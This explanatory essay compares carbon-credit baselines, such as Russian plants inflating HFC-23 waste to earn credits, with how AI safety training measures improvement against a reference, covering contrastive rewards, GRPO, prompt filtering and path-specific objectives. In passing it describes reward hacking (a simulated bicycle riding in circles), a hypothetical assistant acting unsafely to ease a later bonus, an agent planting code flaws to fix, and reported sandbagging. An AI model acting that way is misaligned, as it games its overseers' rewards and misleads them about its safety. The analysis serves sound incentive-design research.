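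Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and doesn't have to be the action a doctor ought to take. Someone who wants to know whether the medicine did harm should compare it with no medicine, which reveals the harm. They also argue that using a default utility has problems. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals some of it, and Eve gives him the same amount, so he ends up with $1. If the default is the $1 he could expect, it implies that Alice did no harm. To count the theft as harm, the default would have to be higher by an amount that depends on how much she stole.

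The reply works for the doctor, but only because someone picked the right comparison for the question, and both approaches require that choice. For crediting safe behavior, a default utility works like a pass mark, which a model may reach even if its safety training contributed nothing. A default action is better suited to measuring that contribution.

### Subtracting estimated harm before training

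In May 2026, Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to build harm into training from existing records, such as patients' treatments and results. They define the harm rate as the probability that the chosen action gives a person a worse outcome than a reference action would have. The method has two stages:

1. Estimate the harm rate for every recorded decision, multiply it by a penalty β, and subtract the result from the recorded outcome.
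2. Learn a policy from the adjusted outcomes with fitted Q-iteration, which estimates the long-run value of each action through repeated rounds of regression.

The difficulty is in the first stage, because nobody ever sees the same person's outcome under both actions. Li and colleagues make two assumptions to get around this. The first is that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the result. The second is that they know how strongly a person's two possible outcomes go together. With normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is then

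Φ((*r*′ − *r*) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′)),

where *r* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, *r*′ and σ′ are the same for the reference action, ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The data contain no information about ρ, but the harm rate can depend heavily on it. If the chosen action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1, the harm rate is 24% when ρ is 0, 16% when it is 0.5, and about 1% when it is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. Without an assumption such as a value for ρ, trial data can only put limits on the harm. In the example of the two treatments, a trial would show 50% recovery without treatment and 80% with either one, which is consistent with any harm between 0 and 0.2.

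Their error bound limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. With high probability, the shortfall is at most

*A* × ε + *B* × log(*n*)/√*n* + *C* × γ<sup>*K*</sup>.

Here ε is the largest error in the estimated harm rates, *n* is the number of recorded decisions, *K* is the number of rounds of regression, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later outcomes count. The factors *A*, *B* and *C* all grow as later outcomes count for more. More data and more rounds shrink the second and third terms. The first term shrinks only if the harm estimates approach the true rates, which they generally won't if ρ is wrong.

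In simulations with 1,000 people and 20 decisions each, the method produced the least harm of the four policies compared and the second-best outcomes, behind a policy that ignored harm. Li and colleagues also tried it on HIV treatment records for 8,916 synthetic patients. There, the policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. With β at 5 or 7, the method's harm rate was roughly 60% to 75% lower, at 0.065 to 0.113, and its average outcome was 13% to 19% lower, at 4.90 to 5.25. Both were still much better than under the recorded treatments, which had an average outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.383.

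These harm rates are estimates from the same kind of formula that the method uses in training, so they don't test its assumptions. Also, the reported rate for the policy that ignored harm is 0.268 at every value of ρ, even though the formula depends on ρ. This makes it hard to tell how robust the results are.

### Four defaults for a language model

Part of this is easier with a language model, because a developer can run the trained model and the default on the same prompts. No hidden factor then determines which model gets which prompt, and the difference between their average scores doesn't depend on the correlation ρ. The correlation matters only if the developer wants to count the individual prompts on which one model responds safely and the other doesn't. For example, if both models respond safely 90% of the time, the default could be safe and the trained model unsafe on anywhere from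 0 to 10% of prompts.

What to compare is less clear. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that a language model agent's actions are often implicit in the text it writes, so replacing individual words is a poor way to explore what else it might have done. They instead compare higher-level features of the behavior. For safety, a useful feature might be whether a response gives dangerous instructions, however the model words it.

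Suppose someone asks a model how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. A grader scores responses from 0 to 1 for safety and usefulness together. A careful answer, which gives the safe limit and explains where to get help, scores 0.9. A flat refusal scores 0.5. With invented scores for four possible defaults, the credits are:

| Default | Default's average score | Credit for the careful answer | Credit for the flat refusal |
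|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Model before safety training | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Version trained only for helpfulness | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Always refusing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

The careful answer earns three times as much credit when compared with the pretrained model as when compared with the model before safety training. The flat refusal is better than the pretrained model's default behavior but worse than that of the model before safety training.

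The model before safety training is usually the best default for judging what safety training did, because that training is almost all it lacks. But like any static baseline, it can go out of date. Comparing against the pretrained model instead credits safety training with everything that came after pretraining, including learning to answer questions at all, and the pretrained model may score low only because it rambles.

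A version of a model trained only for helpfulness can show the model's full capabilities. But if the developer would never have released that version, using it as the default is like crediting a landowner for not cutting down a forest that nobody planned to cut.

Refusal is the closest thing a chatbot has to doing nothing. It is a convenient default to compare against because it requires no second model, but refusing can itself cause harm. Someone who has just taken too many pills needs an answer, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave the records in a worse state than if it had never started.

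The gap between the careful answer and the flat refusal is 0.4 in every row, so if the developer subtracts the default's score, the choice of default mainly affects reported results. The choice can also change the gap if the developer uses a harm penalty, which keeps the original scores but subtracts the amount by which a response falls below the default's average. When the default is the model before safety training, this penalty lowers the flat refusal's score from 0.5 to 0.3 and widens the gap to 0.6. With the other three defaults, the gap stays at 0.4.

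Using each release as the default for the next can also go wrong. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this with an invented example about tuberculosis treatments, ranking their outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

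At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with none. A developer who approved each new model because it did at least as well as the previous one on at least half of the prompts could likewise approve a series of models that leads back to the first one. The problem comes from counting wins and losses without considering their size. All three treatments have an average rank of 3.5, so comparing averages would have shown no improvement at either step.

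## When the party being credited can influence its own baseline

Re-measuring a baseline works well when the measurements come from a forest that belongs to someone other than the party earning the credit. If they come from the credited party, it can gain by making its own baseline worse. The best-documented example is a group of factories that sold carbon credits for destroying waste gases and then produced more of the gases.

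### Factories that made more waste

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant. A factory can release it or burn it. If a program credits all the HFC-23 a factory burns, its baseline is

baseline emissions = HCFC-22 produced × waste rate,

where the waste rate is the tons of HFC-23 per ton of HCFC-22, typically 1.5% to 4%. The factory controls both numbers. Suppose it makes 10,000 tons of HCFC-22 a year at a waste rate of 2% and burns all 200 tons of HFC-23. If it lets the rate rise to 3%, it burns 300 tons. It releases nothing either way, but it now gets credit for another 100 tons. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), each ton of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, so the extra waste would be worth 1.17 million credits.

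This happened in Russia under Joint Implementation, the CDM's counterpart for industrialized countries. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* (2015) covers three projects at two sites, where four plants burned HFC-23 or another potent gas, SF₆. It compares the plants' monitoring reports with their earlier waste levels and their own forecasts. Two of the projects began under CDM rules that included safeguards against inflating the baseline. In June 2011 the projects dropped the safeguards, retroactive to the start of 2010. Waste generation jumped in that same quarter to levels the plants had never recorded or forecast, and it stayed high. Most of the increase came from producing more waste per unit of useful product, not from higher production.

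The third project, for SF₆ at a plant in Perm, never had safeguards. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, the plant's waste rate was 2% before it could earn credits and 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. The project's approval came only in 2011 or 2012, with credits backdated to 2008. The plant may have expected the credits, or some of the increase may exist only in its records. (The records of the other two projects contain impossible figures, such as more HFC-23 burned than generated.)

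Across the four plants, the excess came to about 28 to 33 million credits, or 66% to 79% of those issued for periods without safeguards. The extra gas did no direct harm if the plants burned it, but the excess credits did damage because buyers could use them instead of cutting their own emissions, as *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) explains.

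These projects were probably additional, since the plants had no other reason to burn the gas. They still earned far too many credits, because the program had to estimate how much gas would have been produced without it and let the plants determine that estimate.

### Caps and their side effects

The CDM limited the problem by tying each factory's credits to its past production. Under the usual rule, which Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) describe in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, the yearly limit on waste that could earn credits was the factory's highest HCFC-22 output in a period ending in 2004, multiplied by either its lowest waste rate in that period or 3%, whichever was smaller. Waste above this limit earned no credits. But the program was already known about in 2003, so factories had a year or more to raise their output before the period ended, and Munnings and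 colleagues cite evidence that some did.

The caps also affected when factories produced waste. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that factories generated significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. Some cut or stopped HCFC-22 production after reaching their limit for the year.

Munnings and colleagues nevertheless estimate that 12 CDM projects in China and Mexico had little net effect on emissions. The caps stayed fixed while demand for HCFC-22 grew, so factories eventually burned a lot of HFC-23 without credit, which roughly made up for the earlier over-crediting. The estimate depends on what the factories would have emitted without the program. The forecasts behind it range from 84,000 to 145,000 tons of HFC-23 for all developing countries between 2002 and 2013, so the uncredited burning could easily have offset the over-crediting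 less closely than estimated.

In November 2011, the CDM's regulators cut the highest waste rate they would credit from 3% to 1%, according to EIA, an environmental campaign group. Even well-run factories have waste rates above 1%, so producing extra waste no longer earned them anything. A factory with a rate of 2% would get credit for only half the gas it burned, but it could still profit from burning all of it because credits were worth so much more than the cost of burning.

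### Nothing for those who acted early

A factory that was already burning its waste gas before the program began should earn no credit for continuing. SEI applies this rule to the Russian plants, arguing that only destruction beyond past levels should count. The rule measures additionality correctly, but it pays the factory that polluted for years and gives nothing to the competitor that was already burning its gas. It also gives any factory that expects a credit program a reason to delay burning its gas until the program starts.

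Crediting only improvements over a baseline can even give a party a reason to hide its earlier good behavior. Two of the Russian projects originally reported that they had burned some of their HFC-23 before they could earn credits. In 2011, both said this was wrong and that they had burned none. One auditor had confirmed the original account, and a different auditor confirmed the new one.

Paying early actors afterwards has the opposite problem. Joint Implementation's largest project captured gas that Russian oil fields would otherwise have flared. The company behind it decided to build it in 2003, before the Kyoto Protocol was in force, and in 2007 chose not to seek credits for the whole project because of the paperwork costs. It applied in 2011 and received more than 77 million credits, all retroactive. SEI considers it implausible that the credits caused the project.

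A promise made in advance is different, because people can act on it. A program could announce that it will credit anyone who acts before it opens, using a baseline from before the announcement. This removes the reason to wait, though it also credits people who would have acted early anyway. An award for the AI developer whose models improved most since last year would need a similar rule, or it would favor developers who had put off their safety work.

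### The ratchet effect

Economists have studied this problem in planned economies. A factory that beat its target one year got a higher target the next, so its manager had a reason to hold back. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current performance to set future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning" and models the manager's choice between a larger reward now and easier targets later.

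A simple version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an agent earns its performance minus a baseline in every period, indefinitely. After each period the baseline moves a fraction λ of the way toward the latest performance, and a reward one period later is worth γ times as much to the agent as the same reward now. One extra unit of performance earns 1 today. It also raises the next baseline by λ, the one after by λ(1 − λ), and so on. Adding up these later losses and subtracting them leaves

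net reward for one extra unit = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ + γλ).

With a fixed baseline (λ = 0), the agent keeps the full reward. If γ is 0.9, it keeps 18% when the baseline moves halfway each time and 10% when the baseline moves all the way. When the baseline moves, an agent that cares more about the future has less reason to do well now.

The effect also appears in experiments. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports substantial ratchet effects among people playing firms and workers. These effects nearly disappeared when the labor market was competitive, probably because workers who can go elsewhere don't have to accept tougher targets. An AI model in training doesn't have that option. Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret, because *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that some earlier tests could detect the effect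 where none existed.

### Two rounds of credit

Suppose an AI agent behaves safely at level *x*<sub>1</sub> in round one and *x*<sub>2</sub> in round two. It starts with a baseline of *b*, and its round-one behavior becomes the baseline for round two. Its total credit is

(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *b*) + (*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>) = *x*<sub>2</sub> − *b*.

Behaving well in round one raises the baseline for round two by the same amount, so the agent earns nothing for it in the end. With more rounds, the same happens in every round except the last. If safe behavior takes any effort, the agent does best by saving it for the final round.

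The table gives the total credit when *b* is 0, safe behavior counts as 1 and unsafe behavior as 0.

| Round one, round two | Fixed baseline | Baseline reset each round | Reset each round, losses not charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe, safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe, unsafe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unsafe, unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gains-only rule, used in the last column, rewards relapses over a longer period. Over ten rounds, an agent that is always safe earns 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards. An agent that alternates between safe and unsafe behavior earns 1 every other round, for a total of 5.

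The AI security tax credit that Haykel describes has this weakness, because it pays only in years when a developer's spending rises. A developer that spends $40 million every year gets nothing. One that alternates between $20 million and $60 million spends the same amount on average. If the rule works as in the published example, that developer collects 25% of $60 million, or $15 million, every second year.

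Crediting only improvements on the agent's best earlier level would stop the cycling, because each gain could earn credit only once. But the agent would then have no incentive to stay at its best level after reaching it.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a similar loophole. The researchers trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. To help it learn, they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, and collected the reward each time it headed toward the goal.

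Extra rewards that guide learning are called shaping rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form that avoids such loopholes. The developer assigns a potential Φ(*s*) to every state *s*, such as a number that rises as the bicycle nears the goal. Moving from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ again sets how much later rewards count. Over an episode of *T* steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends. The discounted total is

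γ<sup>*T*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>).

If the developer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends, the total shaping reward is −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) whatever the agent does, because the agent can't change the starting state. Like a baseline that doesn't depend on the response, this total doesn't change the ranking of policies.

In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives a small example with γ = 1. A bicycle can move forward or back along a row of four positions. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal from the last position gives 100. Adding 3 for every forward move makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back is still worth −1. A round trip now earns 1, so an agent with unlimited time does better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the developer also subtracts 3 for every backward move, a round trip earns −2, as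 it did without shaping.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that the form is also necessary in general, because any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best in some environments. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with better guesses about how much each action is worth. It speeds up learning without giving the agent a new goal.

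Credit for improving on the previous round is a shaping reward too, with the latest safety level as the potential and γ = 1. A developer can safely add it to a scheme that already rewards safe behavior in every round, provided the potential returns to 0 at the end. It can't replace that scheme, because the shaping terms are designed to cancel, which leaves the agent no lasting reason to be safe.

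### When a language model could do this

Group-relative training resets its baseline, the group's average reward, with every new group of responses. Each response does influence that average, because its own reward is part of it. With *n* responses,

reward − group average = (1 − 1/*n*) × (reward − average of the others).

In a group of eight, this shrinks every credit by an eighth and changes nothing else.

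Reinforcing a safe response raises the average reward in later batches, so later safe responses earn less credit. But the algorithm never counts that loss against the earlier response, because it scores each response within its own group and treats the group's average as fixed when it updates the model. Ordinary group-relative training therefore doesn't push a model to behave badly now so that it can improve later.

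*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) offers a general test. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a causal path runs from its decisions, through that thing, to the reward it is maximizing. In group-relative training, a response can affect later averages, but those averages affect rewards that don't count toward that response.

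The path could open if one episode covered several baseline updates. For example, a company's assistant might work all year, remember earlier months, and earn a monthly bonus for making fewer unsafe decisions than the month before. If training rewards it for the year's total, it could benefit from making more unsafe decisions in January so that February's bonus is easier to earn. An agent might also work this out from a description of the bonus, without being trained on it. The test can only rule an incentive out, so an open path doesn't prove that an agent would use it. Researchers have seen AI models deliberately underperform in some tests, so the possibility is worth taking seriously, but those results don't show that any model has done so to lower its own baseline.

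### Baselines out of the agent's reach

The most direct remedy is to calculate the baseline from a policy the agent can't affect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a general method for removing an agent's incentive to manipulate some part of its surroundings, which they call the delicate state, *Z*:

1. Choose a default policy that doesn't depend on what the agent does.
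2. Estimate how *Z* would have developed under that policy.
3. Score the agent's action as if *Z* had developed that way, whatever really happened to it.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way around earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. Under the new objective, training scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because scoring starts from the situation at that point.

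For credit, the delicate state is the baseline. In the two-round example, a frozen policy would supply a baseline *b*<sub>2</sub> for round two in place of *x*<sub>1</sub>, and the total credit would be

(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *b*) + (*x*<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>).

Nothing the agent does in round one affects *b*<sub>2</sub>, so safe behavior earns its full reward in both rounds. The CDM's 1% limit worked similarly, because no factory could raise it by producing more waste.

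The developer could keep the baseline current by updating it using other agents that don't earn the credit, but only if the credited agent can't influence them. For example, training a comparison agent on text that the credited agent wrote would let the credited agent influence the baseline again.

Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that the agent leaves the delicate state alone. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation system in which people grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in people's preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Outside a simulation, the estimates in step 2 also rest on assumptions that experiments usually can't check once an effect takes more than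 one step.

The point at which the frozen policy takes over also matters. Suppose a coding agent earns credit for every security flaw it fixes that a frozen copy of it would have missed, and no penalty for creating flaws. If the copy starts from the code as the agent left it, the agent can write an obscure flaw and then earn credit for fixing it, much as the Russian plants made gas in order to burn it. Starting the copy from the original code and comparing the two finished programs removes that opportunity. But the developer must then run the copy through the whole project, and the longer the agent and the copy work separately, the more their results will differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

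## Training experiments that reward improvement over a reference

Several research teams have trained language models on rewards measured against a reference, which was a frozen model, a fixed answer, or the model's own current average reward. Their results show what such rewards do in practice, although none of the teams set out to measure additionality.

### Subtracting the old model's score

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, tried the simplest version. They wanted to make training less sensitive to mistakes by the reward model, and their method has three steps:

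1. Before reinforcement learning, sample up to five answers to every training prompt from the starting model.
2. Score these answers with the reward model and average the scores.
3. During training, subtract that average from the score of each new answer to the same prompt.

This gives every prompt its own fixed baseline. If the starting model's answers to a prompt average 2.0, a new answer that scores 2.5 earns a reward of 0.5.

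The researchers trained Llama 7B, an early open model from Meta, and compared it with versions trained by two standard methods. One was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model, which here used the full score. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers that people have ranked, without a reward model. GPT-4 compared the answers, and three people judged the cases where it didn't produce a clear winner.

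| Contrastive rewards against | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, harmlessness data | 32.4% | 52.9% | 14.7% |
| DPO, harmlessness data | 40.2% | 31.4% | 28.4% |
| PPO, safety data | 36.7% | 32.7% | 30.6% |
| DPO, safety data | 36.3% | 29.7% | 34.0% |

The harmlessness results come from about 100 prompts, enough that the lead over PPO is unlikely to be due to chance. The safety results are weaker. On 500 prompts from the safety data, the contrastive model beat PPO in 51.8% of comparisons according to one automatic judge, which is close to chance, and in 76.3% according to another. In a separate test with Mistral 7B, prompts designed to draw out dangerous answers succeeded 4.3% of the time after contrastive training and 11.6% after PPO.

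Shen and colleagues argue that their reward encourages improvement over the starting model. They support this with a formula for the average credit, which includes the probability that the new answer's score differs from the old one's. But the size of the average credit doesn't determine what the model learns. Subtracting a fixed baseline for each prompt doesn't change which policy is best, so the full reward already gave the model just as much reason to improve, and any gain must come from how training runs.

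Part of the lead over PPO may come from the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward. Almost any model scores high on some prompts and low on others, and the critic has to learn which are which. Subtracting the starting model's average score on each prompt removes much of that difference in advance. This would explain why, on helpfulness data, the lead grew from 2.9 percentage points with one sampled answer to 18.5 with five, although the best policy is the same in both cases.

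Another part may come from rescaling. Contrastive credits are smaller than full scores, so Shen and colleagues multiply them by

λ = average full reward / average contrastive reward.

Multiplying the reward by λ can change the best policy, because training also penalizes the model for straying from its starting point. Multiplying the reward by 4, for example, has the same effect on the best policy as cutting that penalty to a quarter. At the start of training, the average contrastive reward is close to zero, so λ could be very large. The contrastive models may simply have had more freedom than the PPO models to move away from their starting point.

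### Curves that change the goal

Other methods subtract the score of a reference answer and then bend the result. A typical reward model learns from pairs of answers, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer the first answer to the second:

σ(*r* − *r*<sub>ref</sub>), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of this probability as the reward. For harmlessness training, the reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness training, the reference is a score that about 15% of the starting model's answers beat. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability itself as the reward.

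Suppose a model can answer in a steady style that always scores 1 point above the reference, or in an uneven style that scores 5 above it half the time and 2 below it otherwise.

| Reward | Steady style | Uneven style |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 1 | 1.5 |
| Probability | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Log of probability | −0.31 | −1.07 |

Rewarding the plain difference favors the uneven style, as rewarding the full score would, while both curves favor the steady style. With a curve, the choice of reference also matters, because it determines where on the curve each answer falls.

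The logarithmic version does almost the opposite of a rule that rewards only gains above a baseline. When an answer scores 3 points below the reference, a small increase in its score raises the reward by 95% of that increase. When the answer scores 3 points above, the same increase raises the reward by only 5% of it. The model therefore gains most by bringing its worst answers up to the reference. Wang and colleagues justify this with a case in which people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a standard-strength penalty for straying from the original model, plain rewards would make the second answer ten times as likely relative to the first as it was before training, though a reader would hardly notice the difference between them. The logarithmic version would raise the second answer's relative likelihood by only about 1%.

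The logarithm also prevents an answer from making up for being unsafe by being very helpful. If one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 99% of the time on helpfulness but only 45% on harmlessness, their plain rewards add up to the same total. With the logarithms, training favors the first answer by a factor of about 1.8.

In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, this method trained models to be both helpful and harmless better than plain addition did, whatever the strength of the penalty for straying. Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting the reference score without applying the curve, and performance didn't change. This supports the argument about contrastive rewards, because the subtraction is the part of the method that looks most like crediting an improvement.

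Fu and colleagues' results also suggest that the reference contributes less than the curve. They trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to the starting model's, correcting for length. With the plain reward, the model learned to exploit the reward model's flaws and won only 0.1% of comparisons. With the probability as the reward, it won 70.8%. A method that squeezed scores into a range from 0 to 1 without a reference answer won 67.0%, and the logarithmic version won 47.6%. Using a reference did help curves of this shape, because a model that starts level with the reference starts on the steepest part. The benefit was smaller with a training method that has no critic, so steadier learning by the critic probably explains much of it.

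### Paying an advisor for what it adds

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of crediting only an improvement. In it, a small model is trained to advise a frozen AI agent partway through a task. At a random point in the task, the advisor writes 16 different critiques, and the agent continues once with each of them. A critique scores 1 if the agent then succeeds and 0 if it fails, and training compares that score with the average of all 16.

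Some of those successes would have happened without any advice. Polezhaev and colleagues therefore tried two other rewards:

- They ran the agent several times without a critique, and credited each critique with the amount by which it beat the agent's average result.
- They ran the agent twice from the same point with the same random numbers, once with the critique and once without, and credited the difference.

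Polezhaev and colleagues point out that the subtracted baseline doesn't affect the average update, at least before the algorithm applies its limits on each step. In a test on 20 tasks, crediting improvement over the no-critique average did better early in training and worse later. The paired version rose earlier than the others. But the curves are smoothed and have no error bars, so the test can't establish which reward is best. Both alternatives also require extra runs of the agent, and the researchers kept the simpler reward.

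Polezhaev and colleagues suggest an explanation for the weakness late in training. Suppose the agent succeeds 20% of the time without a critique, 40% with critique A and 70% with critique B. Measured against the no-critique baseline, A earns 0.2 and B earns 0.5, so training reinforces both. Measured against their average of 55%, A earns −0.15 and B earns 0.15, so training discourages A. The gap is 0.3 either way, but the sign can matter because the algorithm limits increases and decreases in probability differently. Once nearly all critiques are better than none, comparing them with no critique no longer helps much in choosing between them. Polezhaev and colleagues propose starting with the no-critique baseline and gradually shifting to the group average.

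The no-critique comparison was much more useful for judging the finished advisor. On questions that require several searches, the agent succeeded 21.6% of the time alone and 46.9% with the trained advisor. Training the agent itself then raised its success rate without advice to 49.7%. An advisor trained with the original agent added only 2.0 points to that rate, while a new advisor trained with the improved agent added 13.9. The value of advice therefore depends heavily on how well the agent would have done without it, which the training reward did not take into account.

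### Comparing a model with its own average

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the group-relative training of earlier sections, has no critic and needs no frozen model for its baseline. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage of

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In a group of eight answers where seven are safe and earn 1, and one is unsafe and earns 0, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each safe answer gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the unsafe one about −2.65. If only one answer is safe, it gets about +2.65 and the others get about −0.38. More generally, when a share *s* of the group is safe, safe answers get √((1 − *s*)/*s*) and unsafe ones get −√(*s*/(1 − *s*)), so the rarer behavior always gets the advantage with the larger magnitude.

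This dynamic baseline tracks the model's current behavior, not what the model would have done without training. Contrastive rewards would have no effect under GRPO, because first subtracting a frozen model's score from each reward lowers the group's average by the same amount.

If all eight answers are safe, each reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. If all eight are unsafe, every advantage is also 0. Researchers call these zero-variance prompts, and the model learns nothing from their rewards. If the model answers safely with probability *p*, and the answers are independent, the chance of a mixed group of eight is

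1 − *p*<sup>8</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>.

| Probability of a safe answer | Mixed group of 8 | Mixed group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

At *p* = 0.99, the model learns from only about one group in 13. The formula is symmetric between safe and unsafe answers, so the same is true of a model that answers a request safely 1% of the time.

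### Screening out prompts that teach nothing

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 answers to each math problem and discards the problem if all of them are right or all are wrong. It keeps drawing new problems until the batch is full. The discarded problems wouldn't have changed the model's behavior, so the benefit comes from the problems that replace them. Without this filter, a growing share of each batch goes to problems the model has already learned to solve.

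In tests of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a US math competition, adding the filter to the researchers' other changes raised the score from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain from any single step, though the order in which they added the changes may have affected the size of each gain.

The filter automatically screens for additionality. Unlike a carbon program, the algorithm can check additionality directly, by sampling the model's answers. If the model always gets a problem right, rewarding it again produces no improvement, so the algorithm trains on other problems instead.

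But the filter also drops every problem that the model always gets wrong. A conservation program that did the same would reject landowners who were certain to log, as well as those who never would. This is mostly harmless in math, since the model may be able to solve those problems later, but in safety training the filter would discard the harmful requests that the model answers every time, where there is the most room to improve.

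The filter is also expensive, because the algorithm has to generate all the answers before it can discard them. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, instead train a small network alongside the model to predict how often it will solve each problem. They skip any problem with a predicted success rate below 20% or above 80%. This resembles the simulated conservation auctions that scored bids by how much they were likely to change. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

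| Method | Average math score | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 GPU-hours |
| *DAPO* | 39.8% | 905 GPU-hours |
| Predicted success rate | 39.4% | 530 GPU-hours |

Prediction therefore gave most of the benefit with almost no extra compute. With a larger model, the gain over GRPO ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on how many problems were too easy or too hard. A safety version would need different limits, since a cutoff of 80% would skip a request that the model answers harmfully 15% of the time.

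*ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) screens problems more strictly. It trains only on problems that the model gets wrong at least half the time, and permanently removes any that the model gets right more than 80% of the time. The method contrasts good answers with bad ones directly, without calculating advantages. On six math tests, it averaged 63.0% with the strict threshold and 58.9% with the ordinary filter. The strict threshold didn't help DAPO, which scored 61.5% with it and 61.8% without. Scores on individual tests varied by several points between repeats, so DAPO's 0.3-point difference means little. The best threshold seems to depend on the training method as well as on how much the model still has to learn.

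Permanently removing mastered prompts would be risky for safety. With eight samples, a prompt counts as mastered if at least seven answers are right. A model that answers a harmful request safely only 70% of the time would meet that threshold in about 26% of groups, and one such group is enough to remove the prompt permanently.

The published formula counts an answer as good if it ties for the best score in its group. If all eight answers are equally wrong, they all tie, so the rule as written would mark the problem as mastered and remove it. Zhang and Stratos indicate that hard problems can come back later, so their code may well handle this case differently. Still, this mistake is easy to make when success is judged only by comparing answers within a group.

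### When every answer is unsafe

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* that zero-variance prompts are a serious problem for safety training. They used GRPO to train reasoning models, with a reward of 1 for a safe response to a harmful prompt and 0 for an unsafe one. Half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe and so provided no training signal. They call this "advantage collapse".

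The main experiments covered four models. The table shows each model's average error, which combines the rate of harmful answers on three tests with the rate of refusing harmless requests on a fourth. The last column gives the results for Beacon, the repaired method.

| Model | Before safety training | Plain GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58% | 24.94% | 1.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57% | 15.52% | 1.88% |
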